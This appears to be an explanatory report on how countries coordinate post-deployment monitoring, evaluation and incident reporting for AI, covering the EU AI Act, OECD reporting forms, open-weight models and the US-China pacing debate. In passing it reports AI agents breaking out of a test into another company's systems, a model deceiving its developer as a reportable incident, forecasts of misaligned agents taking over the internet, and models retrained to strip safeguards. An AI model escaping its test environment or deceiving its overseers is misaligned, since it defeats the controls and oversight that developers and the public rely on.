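# How countries coordinate on monitoring, evaluating and setting norms for deployed AI

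## Why monitoring deployed AI crosses borders

Governments, companies and independent experts in different countries coordinate on artificial intelligence (AI) systems that are already in use. They gather evidence of how the systems behave, test them, agree on what they expect of the people who build and use them, and warn each other when a system does harm. They need to work across borders because a few countries build the most capable systems and nearly every country uses them. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 counts 59 notable models from American developers in the previous year and one from British developers, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo on AI safety in the United States and China.

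Post-deployment monitoring means collecting and examining evidence of how an AI system behaves, and what harm it does, once people are using it. It complements evaluations, the structured tests of a model's capabilities or safety that developers often run before release. In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) argue that testing before release cannot fully predict a system's effects, because harm depends on who uses the system, for what, and with which other tools. They want governments to connect three kinds of evidence: which businesses build a model into their products, what people do with those products, and what happens to people as a result. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) uses the same three categories.

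An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, though laws differ on exactly which events count. A hazard is an event or condition that could plausibly lead to an incident, and a near miss is an event that almost caused harm and reveals a failure that could recur. Continuing harm is spread over many users and a long time, so there is no single event to report.

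### From the developer to the injured person

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a company in California develops a language model, and a cloud host runs it on servers in Japan. A software firm in Singapore pays for access and builds a tool that ranks job applications. An employer in Germany buys the tool, and a woman in Kenya applies to that employer for a remote job. The model tends to give lower scores to applicants with names like hers, and she gets no interview.

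The developer knows how the model performed in tests, but how much it sees of daily use depends on its arrangements with the host. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists what counts: death or bodily injury after someone steals or tampers with the weights or after a loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that increases such a risk. This definition does not cover a skewed ranking of job applicants.

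The host receives usage data in bulk. Stein and colleagues note that its customers still expect privacy, though a host may process the data anonymously for safety or commercial purposes. The host could probably count the requests from recruitment firms, but it would be unlikely to notice the bias, because the automated filters that Sidhu and colleagues describe screen for harmful or forbidden content, and a list of candidates contains none. Japanese law affects what the host may do with the data. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is less clear about hosts. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the statute by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows six kinds of "operator": provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer and distributor. The list does not name companies that only run somebody else's model.

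The Singapore firm is best placed to detect the failure. Its software takes in applications and returns rankings, so it could compare results across names. Although the firm is outside the EU, the AI Act applies to it as a provider because it places the tool on the EU market. Recruitment tools count as high-risk under the Act, and Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the rule that providers of high-risk systems keep automatic logs "when under their control". If the host or the employer holds the logs, the firm has none to keep. The duty does not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone the rules for this class of system until December 2027.

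The employer sees a ranked list of applicants for one vacancy at a time. It is a "deployer" under the EU AI Act, and its establishment in Germany is enough to make it subject to EU law. It has records of whom it rejected, but perhaps not of why.

The applicant was harmed, but she sees only a polite refusal and has none of the evidence. The Act's scope includes affected people "located in the Union", but she is in Nairobi. Kenyan law may give her some protection, but the Kenyan authorities would have to look for the facts in Germany, Singapore and Japan.

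The host has data on who uses the model, the software firm has data on how they use it, and the effect appears in a third country. Someone has to combine this information to show that the tool discriminates. As Sidhu and colleagues point out, no single organisation sees every sign of harm. They cite an analysis of production incidents in generative AI cloud services, in which people reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors caught the rest. Those operators had strong reasons to look for incidents in their own services, so detecting harm to outsiders probably depends even more on human reports.

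An authority may also have no practical way to get evidence from a company, even when the law it enforces applies to that company. A German official with good legal grounds against the Singapore firm may still need the cooperation of the firm or another government to obtain records from a server in Japan. Those records contain personal data, so privacy law limits who may pass them on.

The law's treatment of an AI incident depends on the jurisdiction, as a case from 2026 shows. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, reports that Californian officials said the event did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, while OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. The harm occurred in testing, before any customer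 was involved, but the same difference could arise with a deployed system.

### When anyone can download the model

In the cases so far, the developer or the host could at least switch the model off. They lose that control when the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves, because anyone with the file and suitable hardware can then run it. People often call such models open source. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls most of them "open-weight" instead, because a developer may withhold the training data and code or restrict how the weights are used.

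*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do with a model it hosts: monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The developer loses all of these abilities over a downloaded copy. The new holder can retrain the copy, remove its safety mechanisms, build it into an autonomous agent and pass it on, all without the developer knowing. Retraining to remove safeguards is common. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) counts thousands of text models altered for that purpose, and adds that a model may be modified in many stages, often in several jurisdictions, before it reaches a user.

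Monitoring is still sometimes possible when a model's weights can be downloaded. Stein and colleagues distinguish three arrangements. In the first two, a cloud provider offers the open model as a service or an application developer runs it on rented servers, and a host still receives usage data. In the third, firms or individuals run the model on their own machines, which leaves many small hosts and no practical way to collect data at scale. If the Singapore firm in the example did this, the California developer and the Japanese host would both drop out of the chain, and only the firm and its customer would have anything to show an investigator.

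Legal remedies work better for hosted models than for downloaded ones. The AI Act defines a recall as getting a system returned to its provider, taken out of service or disabled. A company that hosts its own model can do this quickly, but one whose model is on thousands of hard drives would have to find and persuade each owner. The Act defines withdrawal as preventing further supply, so a developer could take down the official file, but copies on other sites and in other countries would remain. The Act also exempts systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk or fall under its prohibitions or transparency rules. Private licences do little to fill these gaps. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites the alleged military use of Meta's models despite an explicit ban in the licence.

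Some indirect evidence remains. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) suggests monitoring abuse of comparable hosted models, checking altered versions that appear on public sites, and sharing early warnings. Developers can also embed a watermark in a model's output or a fingerprint in the model itself, but both are harder to maintain once others can modify the weights. The framework acknowledges that the indirect methods do not close the monitoring gap. This gap matters more than it used to because, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes, open-weight models have come considerably closer to the best closed ones.

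Open weights make monitoring harder, but they also make it easier to evaluate models across borders. A country with no AI developer of its own can test an open model without asking a foreign company for permission. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* opposes open release for the most capable systems, yet it counts independent auditing and adaptation to underserved languages among the benefits of open weights.

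### What countries can align, and how closely

Countries may want to align four things, and the job applicant's case involves all of them. The first is what companies monitor, such as whether the maker of a recruitment tool has to compare its rankings across groups. The second is how evaluators test models, so that the results of a bias test in Singapore are useful in Germany. The third is professional norms, the standards that members of an occupation expect of one another whether or not a law enforces them. Recruiters, for example, might expect each other to read some of the applications that the software ranked lowest. The fourth is what governments tell each other, such as whether a German authority that found the fault would inform Kenya.

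Agreement on any of these can be loose or tight. Identical rules use the same text everywhere, as the AI Act does across the EU's member states. Sometimes one legislature copies another's text, as New York did when it adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident in the final version of its own law. Compatible rules differ in wording but are similar enough that a company can reuse most of one country's report for another. Mutual recognition goes further, with one country accepting another's test results or certificates without repeating the work. Governments can also exchange information without changing their rules.

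Making rules identical across countries is not always worth the negotiation. Sidhu and colleagues think countries will have to reconcile conflicting definitions of an incident, which cause friction because the definition determines who must report what. In their view, competing schemes for classifying incidents cause fewer problems, since a database can use one scheme that sorts events by cause and another that sorts them by harm.

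Sharing information is the least demanding option, but a government cannot pass on what no company has told it. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to open a channel for AI incidents, but, as Delo points out, no US federal law requires developers to report safety incidents to the government. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, has proposed a voluntary pilot for sharing reports of failures and near misses, partly because most safety information now comes from developers. The pilot would start with common categories and a secure way to report. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) says expert talks with Finland and Norway are to follow but gives no timetable.

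The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) was signed by nine heads of state or government and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Neither the United States nor China signed. The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluation, but on incidents they only "recognize the value" of aligning their classifications and exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. They also accept that laws should make clear who is responsible when large-scale damage crosses borders. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak, a criticism that the wording on incident sharing supports.

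### The main bodies

The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, writes definitions and a common format for incident reports. It also runs a monitor that collects incidents from the press. These are probably a small part of the total, according to the OECD's *AI Incidents*. The G7, a group of seven large economies, began the Hiroshima process on advanced AI in 2023. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* explains that developers can choose to report on their own risk management under this process, and that the OECD handles the reports.

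UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. UN General Assembly resolutions on such matters do not bind states, but the Security Council can bind them where it finds a threat to peace. The Council met to discuss AI on 23 September 2026.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has direct legal power over companies. It can demand information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and seek their withdrawal, and these powers are backed by fines. But national authorities remain responsible for some areas after the 2026 amendment, including AI in the courts, policing, border control and finance, according to *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

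An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and develops methods for testing them, whatever its present name. The American one is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Under its earlier name, CAISI, it announced voluntary agreements with developers that cover tests before release and assessment afterwards, and it reported more than 40 completed evaluations. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its yearly allocation at $10 million, while Delo puts it at $15 million. Its British counterpart receives several times either amount. The Associated Press adds that CAISSI has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research.

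The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) has ten members, most of them represented by such institutes. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the British institute, AISI, lists them as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Network dates from November 2024 and dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from its title in December 2025. It runs joint tests and finished its first guide to good practice in July 2026. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guide as support for third-party evaluators, who are independent of the developer whose model they test.

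| Body | Can require | Can recommend | Can only discuss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Nothing from companies | Definitions, a format for incident reports | How members enforce their own laws |
| The Network | Nothing | Methods for testing and reporting results | What members do about a bad result |
| EU AI Office | Information, access for tests and corrective action from providers of general-purpose models | Guidelines and codes of practice | Rules outside the EU |
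| G7 | Nothing | Voluntary codes for developers | Members' national laws |
| UNESCO | Nothing from companies | Ethical principles for states | Individual incidents |
| UN | Action by states, through the Security Council, on threats to peace | Policies for states, through the General Assembly | The conduct of individual companies |
| National AI safety institutes | Usually nothing; access rests on agreements | Fixes to developers, testing methods | Whether a company should release a model |

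## Deciding which goals need joint action

International agreements take a long time to negotiate, and a government that signs one gives up some freedom to change its mind later. These drawbacks are worth accepting for some goals but not others. Germany can decide on its own how employers may use software to rank job applicants, but it can do very little alone about a dangerous model that thieves copy from a server in California.

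### Four questions for sorting goals

A government can start by asking whether the harm crosses borders. A chatbot that gives bad advice on Dutch tax mostly harms people who pay Dutch tax, and the Dutch authorities can deal with it. A model that finds flaws in widely used software can harm anyone who runs that software, in any country.

A goal may also need joint action if pursuing it alone would put a country at a disadvantage. Under a strict rule, domestic companies may lose customers, staff or a technical lead, so each government has a reason to wait for the others even if all of them want the rule. Many rules do not create this problem. For example, hospitals will not move to a neighbouring country because they have to record the errors of diagnostic software.

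Then there is the question of whether the evidence lies in several countries, as it did in the Kenyan job applicant's case.

Finally, one country with weak safeguards could undo the work of the rest. If nine countries guard a dangerous model well and a company in the tenth lets its copy leak, all ten face the same danger. A country with poor product labels, by contrast, mostly harms its own consumers.

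If the answer to all four questions is no, the goal can stay national. If the only problem is that evidence is scattered across countries, they usually need compatible rules so that each can use what the others find. Joint action means that governments commit to do the same thing, or do it through a shared body. It suits goals where caution puts a country at a disadvantage or where one weak country is enough to cause failure, because no government can choose sensibly without knowing what the others will do. Harm that crosses borders makes cooperation more urgent, although sometimes the neighbours need only a prompt warning.

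*What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (2024), from the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative, proposes a similar test with four factors: harm to other countries, companies' ability to move to wherever the rules are loosest, differences in countries' capacity to govern, and the need for national systems to work together. It applies these factors to nine policy areas and finds strong benefits from international governance of model evaluations, incident monitoring, risk management, labelling where content comes from, and oversight of companies that rent out computing power. The benefits are lower or mixed for data privacy, the origin of training data, the distribution of chips and the reduction of bias. By this test, the bias that denied the Kenyan applicant her interview is mainly a matter for national rules, and other countries' help is needed only in the search for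 evidence.

Capacity, which is on the Oxford list but not among the four questions above, matters a good deal in practice. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), produced for the World Internet Conference by a team led from Beijing and Cambridge, assessed 24 countries on public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Some governments may have unpublished arrangements, but most of the 24 would probably have to build a reporting system before they could keep a promise to share reports.

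### Barrett's five kinds of global public good

A goal may need joint action and still be very hard to achieve. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett offers a way to tell the easier cases from the harder ones. He divides global public goods, which benefit everyone and which nobody can withhold from anyone, by whose effort determines the result.

One country, or a small group, can supply a *single best effort* good for the whole world. Barrett's example is deflecting an asteroid. A reliable way to detect deception in a language model would be similar, since everyone could use it once one laboratory published it. Such goods may still come late because, as a review of *Why Cooperate?* points out, leaders would prefer that some other country that can afford it pay.

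A *weakest link* good depends on whichever country does least. Polio can spread again from the last country that has it, so eradication requires success everywhere. An *aggregate effort* good depends on the total of all countries' contributions. Cutting greenhouse gases is one example, and according to the same review, Monaco's emissions are too small to matter much. AI incident statistics are another example. Each country's reports make rare failures easier to spot, but losing one small country's reports does little damage.

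Barrett describes *mutual restraint* as "agreeing what states ought not to do". For example, the United States and China agreed in November 2024 not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI (The Korea Times, *AI race needs a brake pedal*, 2026). Restraint is fragile because each side may gain by cheating. *Coordination* means agreeing on what to do, such as which standard of time to use. A country that uses a different standard mostly inconveniences itself, so few do.

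In *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation*, Barrett (2016) uses simple game-theoretic models to explain why states find it relatively easy to coordinate but struggle to cooperate voluntarily and to enforce agreements. States should therefore be able to agree on a common form for reporting AI incidents, but a limit on how fast companies develop AI is among the kinds of agreement they find hardest to keep.

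### An invented example of free riding

Suppose monitoring deployed AI costs a country 6 and brings benefits of 4 to that country and 4 to its neighbour, which faces the same choice. The figures are imaginary and the units do not matter. This table gives the first country's net benefit for each combination of the two countries' choices.

| | Neighbour monitors | Neighbour does not monitor |
|---|---|---|
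| Country monitors | Gains 2 | Loses 2 |
| Country does not monitor | Gains 4 | Gains nothing |

Suppose monitoring costs a country 6 and gives both it and its neighbour a benefit of 4. A country that monitors alone loses 2. If both monitor, each receives 8 and gains 2. But a country that leaves the work to its neighbour gains 4. Whatever the neighbour does, a country does better by 2 if it doesn't monitor, so if both governments follow their own interest, neither monitors and neither gains anything.

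Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. As Barrett (1999) notes, when states play it only once and without any authority above them, they fail to secure the collective good. Governments deal with each other year after year, which makes cooperation easier. A country that stops monitoring gains an extra 2 in the first year, but it forgoes 2 in every later year if its neighbour notices and stops in reply. This threat is weaker in a large group, because a country that stops monitoring to punish one free rider also hurts all the others who kept their word.

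Cheaper monitoring could remove the dilemma. If shared software and a common form cut the cost from 6 to 3, a country would gain 1 by monitoring alone and would have no reason to wait for others. That is a good argument for doing the technical work on formats and tools before anyone negotiates a treaty.

### An invented example of a weakest link

Suppose ten countries each hold a copy of a dangerous model, and every country must contain its copy. If each has a 95% chance of success, independent of the others, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.95^10, or about 60%. There is therefore about a 40% chance that at least one country fails, which means the group fails.

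If nine countries each have a 99% chance of staying secure and a tenth has only a 50% chance, the chance that all ten stay secure is about 46%. If the nine made their own security perfect, that figure would rise only to 50%. If they instead helped the tenth reach 90%, it would rise to about 82%. A rich country that cares only about its own safety may therefore do best to spend money on security in another country's data centres.

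Having fewer holders would also help. If three countries each have a 95% chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is about 86%. This is an argument for limiting the most dangerous models to a few countries, though the countries left out will dislike it.

Real failures are unlikely to be independent. If all ten countries relied on the same security software, they would tend to succeed or fail together, and the chance that all succeed would be between 60% and 95%. The calculation also assumes that every country wants to contain the model. If one of them lets a company publish the weights, the chance of containment falls to zero for all ten.

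### The test applied to eight goals

| Goal | Type of good | Action that fits | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident formats | Coordination | Compatible | The evidence lies in several countries. A few shared fields make reports comparable, even if national laws differ. |
| Urgent warnings | Weakest link | Joint | Harm may spread quickly, and a country that sits on a warning leaves the others exposed. |
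| Evaluation methods | Coordination | Compatible | Countries can use each other's results if they know how testers obtained them. Some variety helps to expose the errors of any single method. |
| Security of model weights | Weakest link | Joint | Nobody can recall a stolen model, and the thief can use it anywhere. |
| Pacing of development | Mutual restraint | Joint | A country that slows down alone may lose its lead, and a rival that carries on can cancel the benefit. |
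| Liability | Coordination | Compatible | The victim and the company may be in different countries, so courts need to fit together. Levels of compensation can differ. |
| Employment rules | Mostly a domestic good | National | Most of the effects fall on a country's own workers and employers. |
| Speech rules | No agreed good | National | Countries disagree about the goal itself. |

Joint action need not involve every country. According to The Korea Times, the United States holds roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union about 5%, so an agreement on pacing among those three would cover nearly all of it. Securing model weights also concerns few countries at first, because few hold the most advanced models. Those countries could agree on a minimum level of protection and let each government enforce it at home. Alternatively, they could certify whole jurisdictions,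 as some researchers propose. Urgent warnings need many more participants, since any country that uses a system might be the first to see it fail.

It is less clear whether evaluation methods need joint action. The Korea Times notes that nine of the twelve leading AI companies set thresholds at which a model becomes powerful enough to need extra caution, but that these have no common benchmark. A regulator who hears that a model is below its developer's threshold therefore learns little about how it compares with a rival's model. This is a strong reason to compare methods and publish how each test works, but a weaker reason to impose one test on everyone, because everyone would then miss the same problems.

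Employment rules have effects abroad too. An employer might move its recruitment to a country that lets software reject applicants without any human check, and an applicant may live in a different country from the employer, as the Kenyan woman did. In those cases, applicants need access to evidence and a court that will hear their claim, but Germany and Kenya do not need to adopt the same hiring law.

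Speech is the clearest case for national rules. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, writes that Chinese policymakers do not want AI to say the "wrong" things about Taiwan or Tiananmen Square, or to produce deepfakes of political leaders. Most new public-facing models in China must pass a series of government tests before release. A joint rule would require China and the democracies to agree on what a chatbot may say about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. Police forces can still cooperate against voice-cloning fraud, since nearly every country forbids fraud.

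### The dispute over pacing

Of the eight goals, pacing has the strongest case for joint action, but it is also the one governments are furthest from agreeing on. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a short open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among them. The blogger thezvi reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and adds that OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed the letter.

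The signatories think that companies may soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They write that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They want the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated research, as quoted by thezvi, but they do not ask for a pause. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they want the ability to brake if necessary, and they disagree with each other about much else.

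The competition they complain about is again a prisoner's dilemma, a comparison Axios makes in the title of *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Some American politicians agree with them. In a statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to coordinate the pace of development among themselves.

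In September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders confirm they have done so, while training continues. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This is his own forecast, but such a botnet would cross borders.

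His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, which Anthropic has promised to do whether or not others follow. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "unchecked" progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". The steps need not come strictly in this order, but the evaluators matter to all three because rivals have little reason to trust a promise to slow down that they cannot check, and evaluators with this access could do some of the checking.

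Amodei also believes that a company can influence its competitors by acting alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the firms they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He says those firms then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, going first is less of a disadvantage than the payoff table suggests, at least among companies. However, the evidence is his own account, and governments have no obvious equivalent of these recruits.

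The sequel calls on Washington to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping the export controls on chips. Amodei rejects stopping AI development completely because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and safe development is possible. Chinese officials had already objected to his first essay because it supported the controls. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson who condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and reports that the state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". It also quotes Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, who asks what cooperation would look like while the United States restricts China's access to computing power.

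Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any deal that would leave it permanently in second place. He proposes that the United States threaten to throttle trade until China accepts limits that bind both sides. The threat might change the payoffs, as a penalty larger than 2 would in the invented example, but it might also persuade Beijing that pacing is really containment. Earlier, Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, stressed the gains from working together and called collaboration the rational American response to China's advances.

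Others doubt that the United States needs China's agreement. mtslive, in *America First*, claims that only one country can produce a frontier model and asks whether it could slow progress by itself. The answer depends on the size of the American lead. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that Amodei also accepts that the lead limits how far democracies can slow down. Chan says the models of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot are nearly as powerful as the best American ones, and KPBS reports that Chinese models are just as capable by some measures. If so, the United States probably has little room to slow down alone.

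### Objections to international rules

President Trump told a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Anews' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) reports that he also acknowledged some "bad elements" that need careful management. His main argument is the race with China. Kumari quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". In September, according to KPBS, he called efforts to slow development a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China get ahead.

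The argument has some force. A limit on development would most constrain the country with three quarters of the computing capacity, and that country would suffer most if a rival cheated. But the argument is about limits on development, and the administration has been willing to cooperate on other goals. It agreed with China on a channel for AI incidents. Four days before the Shenzhen speech, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. Washington can accept sharing warnings and guarding technology more easily because neither requires the United States to slow down.

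Another objection is that nobody yet knows which rules work. If countries try different ones, each can learn from the others' mistakes, whereas a bad global rule fails everywhere and takes years to amend. The US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis made the classic case for such variety in 1932, when he wrote that a state could serve as a laboratory and try experiments "without risk to the rest of the country". Employment rules meet that condition because a failed experiment mostly hurts the country that tried it, but rules for securing model weights do not, because a failure there hurts everyone. Countries also learn little from experiments unless someone can compare the outcomes, so the case for different rules is also a case for compatible incident reports.

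China publicly takes the opposite position to the United States. President Xi Jinping has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization that could set governance rules, and Chinese officials have suggested basing it in Shanghai. Newsmax's *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025) quotes his hope that AI will become a "public good for the international community". Xi wants AI to reach people in all countries, but access to it is easy to withhold through prices or export controls, so it isn't a public good in Barrett's sense. Preventing a global accident would be one, because nobody could keep other countries from benefiting.

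A country can support an international AI body without supporting pacing, which means limiting the speed of AI development. Chan explains that Chinese companies have less computing power and think rapid AI self-improvement is still far off, a view that policymakers in Beijing seem to share. They have little reason to slow down for a crisis they do not expect soon, and their companies want to catch up with American ones. The World Internet Conference report, whose contributors include Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, proposes coordination on evaluation, verification, incident response, the governance of agents and open models, and help for countries with less capacity. The report does not represent any government's position, but its five priorities notably do not include a limit on the speed of development.

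Beijing worries about cyberattacks. KPBS cites an essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who wrote that some nations and organisations can now use AI to find software vulnerabilities at scale, posing serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. American agencies have similar fears about their own networks. Both governments could therefore find urgent warnings useful, even while they disagree about everything related to pacing.

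### What rivals can share

Cooperation on safety can do harm if it gives a rival new capabilities. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines the risks that joint research may advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information, or give one side an opening to harm the other. It concludes that rivals may be able to work together on shared protocols and on ways to verify what AI developers are doing.

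Their criteria help divide some of the goals in the table into parts. Two governments can agree on the fields of an incident report without revealing anything about a model. They can also agree on how testers should record their settings and count failures. A joint test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon is far riskier, because the questions and the good answers are themselves dangerous knowledge. Rivals could also agree on what a secure data centre should withstand without showing each other their defences.

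Verification matters most for pacing, where a lack of trust is a large part of the problem. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on the risks of rapid capability growth and to prepare verification measures. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to work together to develop the technical capacity for verification. IFP presents this as a way to keep options open, since Washington and Beijing would not have to agree to slow down now but would have some means of checking each other if they later decided to.

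## Agreeing on what counts as an incident and how to report it

Governments can agree on what to record when AI causes harm even if they disagree on how fast it should develop. The OECD has drafted a common vocabulary and reporting form. Countries don't have to use either, and the laws that require companies to report incidents are narrower and differ from each other.

### The OECD's definitions

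The OECD's definition of an AI incident covers harm that an AI system causes directly or indirectly. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, list harm to people's physical or mental health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to human rights and other legally protected rights, and to property, communities or the environment. Property includes money and a company's reputation. Misuse counts, so a fraud committed with a cloned voice is an incident even if the software worked as its maker intended.

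A *serious incident* involves more severe forms of the same harms, such as a death or an irreversible disruption of a power grid. A serious incident that also disrupts a whole community and may exceed its capacity to cope is a *disaster*. Near misses count as *hazards*.

Perset and Aranda let each country decide which incidents are serious. They also accept that small incidents can add up to a serious one, which covers continuing harm, but they do not say how many it takes. If a chatbot gives slightly bad medical advice to a million people, one government could record one serious incident and another a million minor ones. The Kenyan job applicant suffered an incident by this definition, because discrimination violates her rights, but countries could disagree about whether it was serious.

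### The common reporting form

Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, turn the definitions into a form with 29 criteria. They began with 88 criteria from the OECD's classification of AI systems, its portal for product recalls, its incident monitor, and an independent incident database. They kept the 10 that appeared in at least three of these four sources and added 19 to fill gaps.

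| Group | Number of criteria | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | 9 | Title, description, link to the AI system, submitter, date, country, evidence, name of the system, developer or deployer |
| Harm details | 4 | Severity, type and amount of harm, any misuse |
| People and planet | 3 | Who was affected, effects on human rights, relevant OECD principles |
| Economic context | 4 | Industry, business function, critical infrastructure, breadth of deployment |
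| Data and input | 1 | Any link to the training data |
| AI model | 3 | Any link to the model, usage rights, interaction between systems |
| Task and output | 2 | What the system does and how autonomously |
| Other information | 3 | Action taken, steps to reproduce the incident, anything else |

Only seven criteria are mandatory: the title, the description, how the AI system relates to the incident, who is reporting, supporting material, severity and type of harm. A report can therefore be complete without the date, the country, the name of the system or the company behind it. This lets members of the public report an incident even if they don't know, for example, which model rejected their application, but a foreign authority cannot tell from such a report whether its own hospitals use the same product. Countries may make more criteria mandatory, and the date, country, system name and company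 would be a sensible start for governments that want to exchange reports.

The form leaves the rest to national law, including who must report, how quickly, and what the authorities do next.

The EU aims to make its incident reports fit with the OECD's, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, but Sidhu and colleagues found considerable differences between the two forms. The Commission's form identifies the product by details such as its serial number and software version. The OECD's form has more on how people were using the system and how autonomous it was. The Commission first asks for a likely cause and leaves the root cause to a final report, while the OECD offers a list of causes from the outset. The Commission's form also concentrates on harm to users, so in the recruitment case, where the user is the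 German employer, it could easily miss the woman who lost the interview.

### What the law requires

Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines a serious incident in terms similar to the OECD's. It lists four kinds of harm, including any infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights (quoted in European Commission draft guidance, 2025), whereas the OECD's definition includes only serious violations of rights. On the wording alone, one discriminatory rejection could be a serious incident under the EU definition and an ordinary incident under the OECD's.

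Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. According to activeMind.legal's *Article 73*, the report goes to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, in the member state where the incident occurred. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or probably did. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets an outer limit of 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which harms or is likely to harm people's collective interests in several member states.

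None of these deadlines applies in practice yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones the high-risk classification rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It does not postpone Article 73 itself, but that article's reporting duty falls on providers of high-risk systems, so it will have little effect until the classification rules apply. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the same two dates for the reporting duty.

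The amended Act also exempts most systems already on the market when the rules begin, unless their makers later change the design significantly. If the Singapore firm launches its recruitment tool before December 2027 and doesn't significantly change the design, it may never have to report under Article 73. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030.

Some reports will go to the EU AI Office instead of a national authority, mainly those from companies that build a high-risk system on their own general-purpose model. There are exceptions for areas such as policing and critical infrastructure. The AI Office must promptly inform the country where the provider or its legal representative is based, which may not be the country where the harm occurred.

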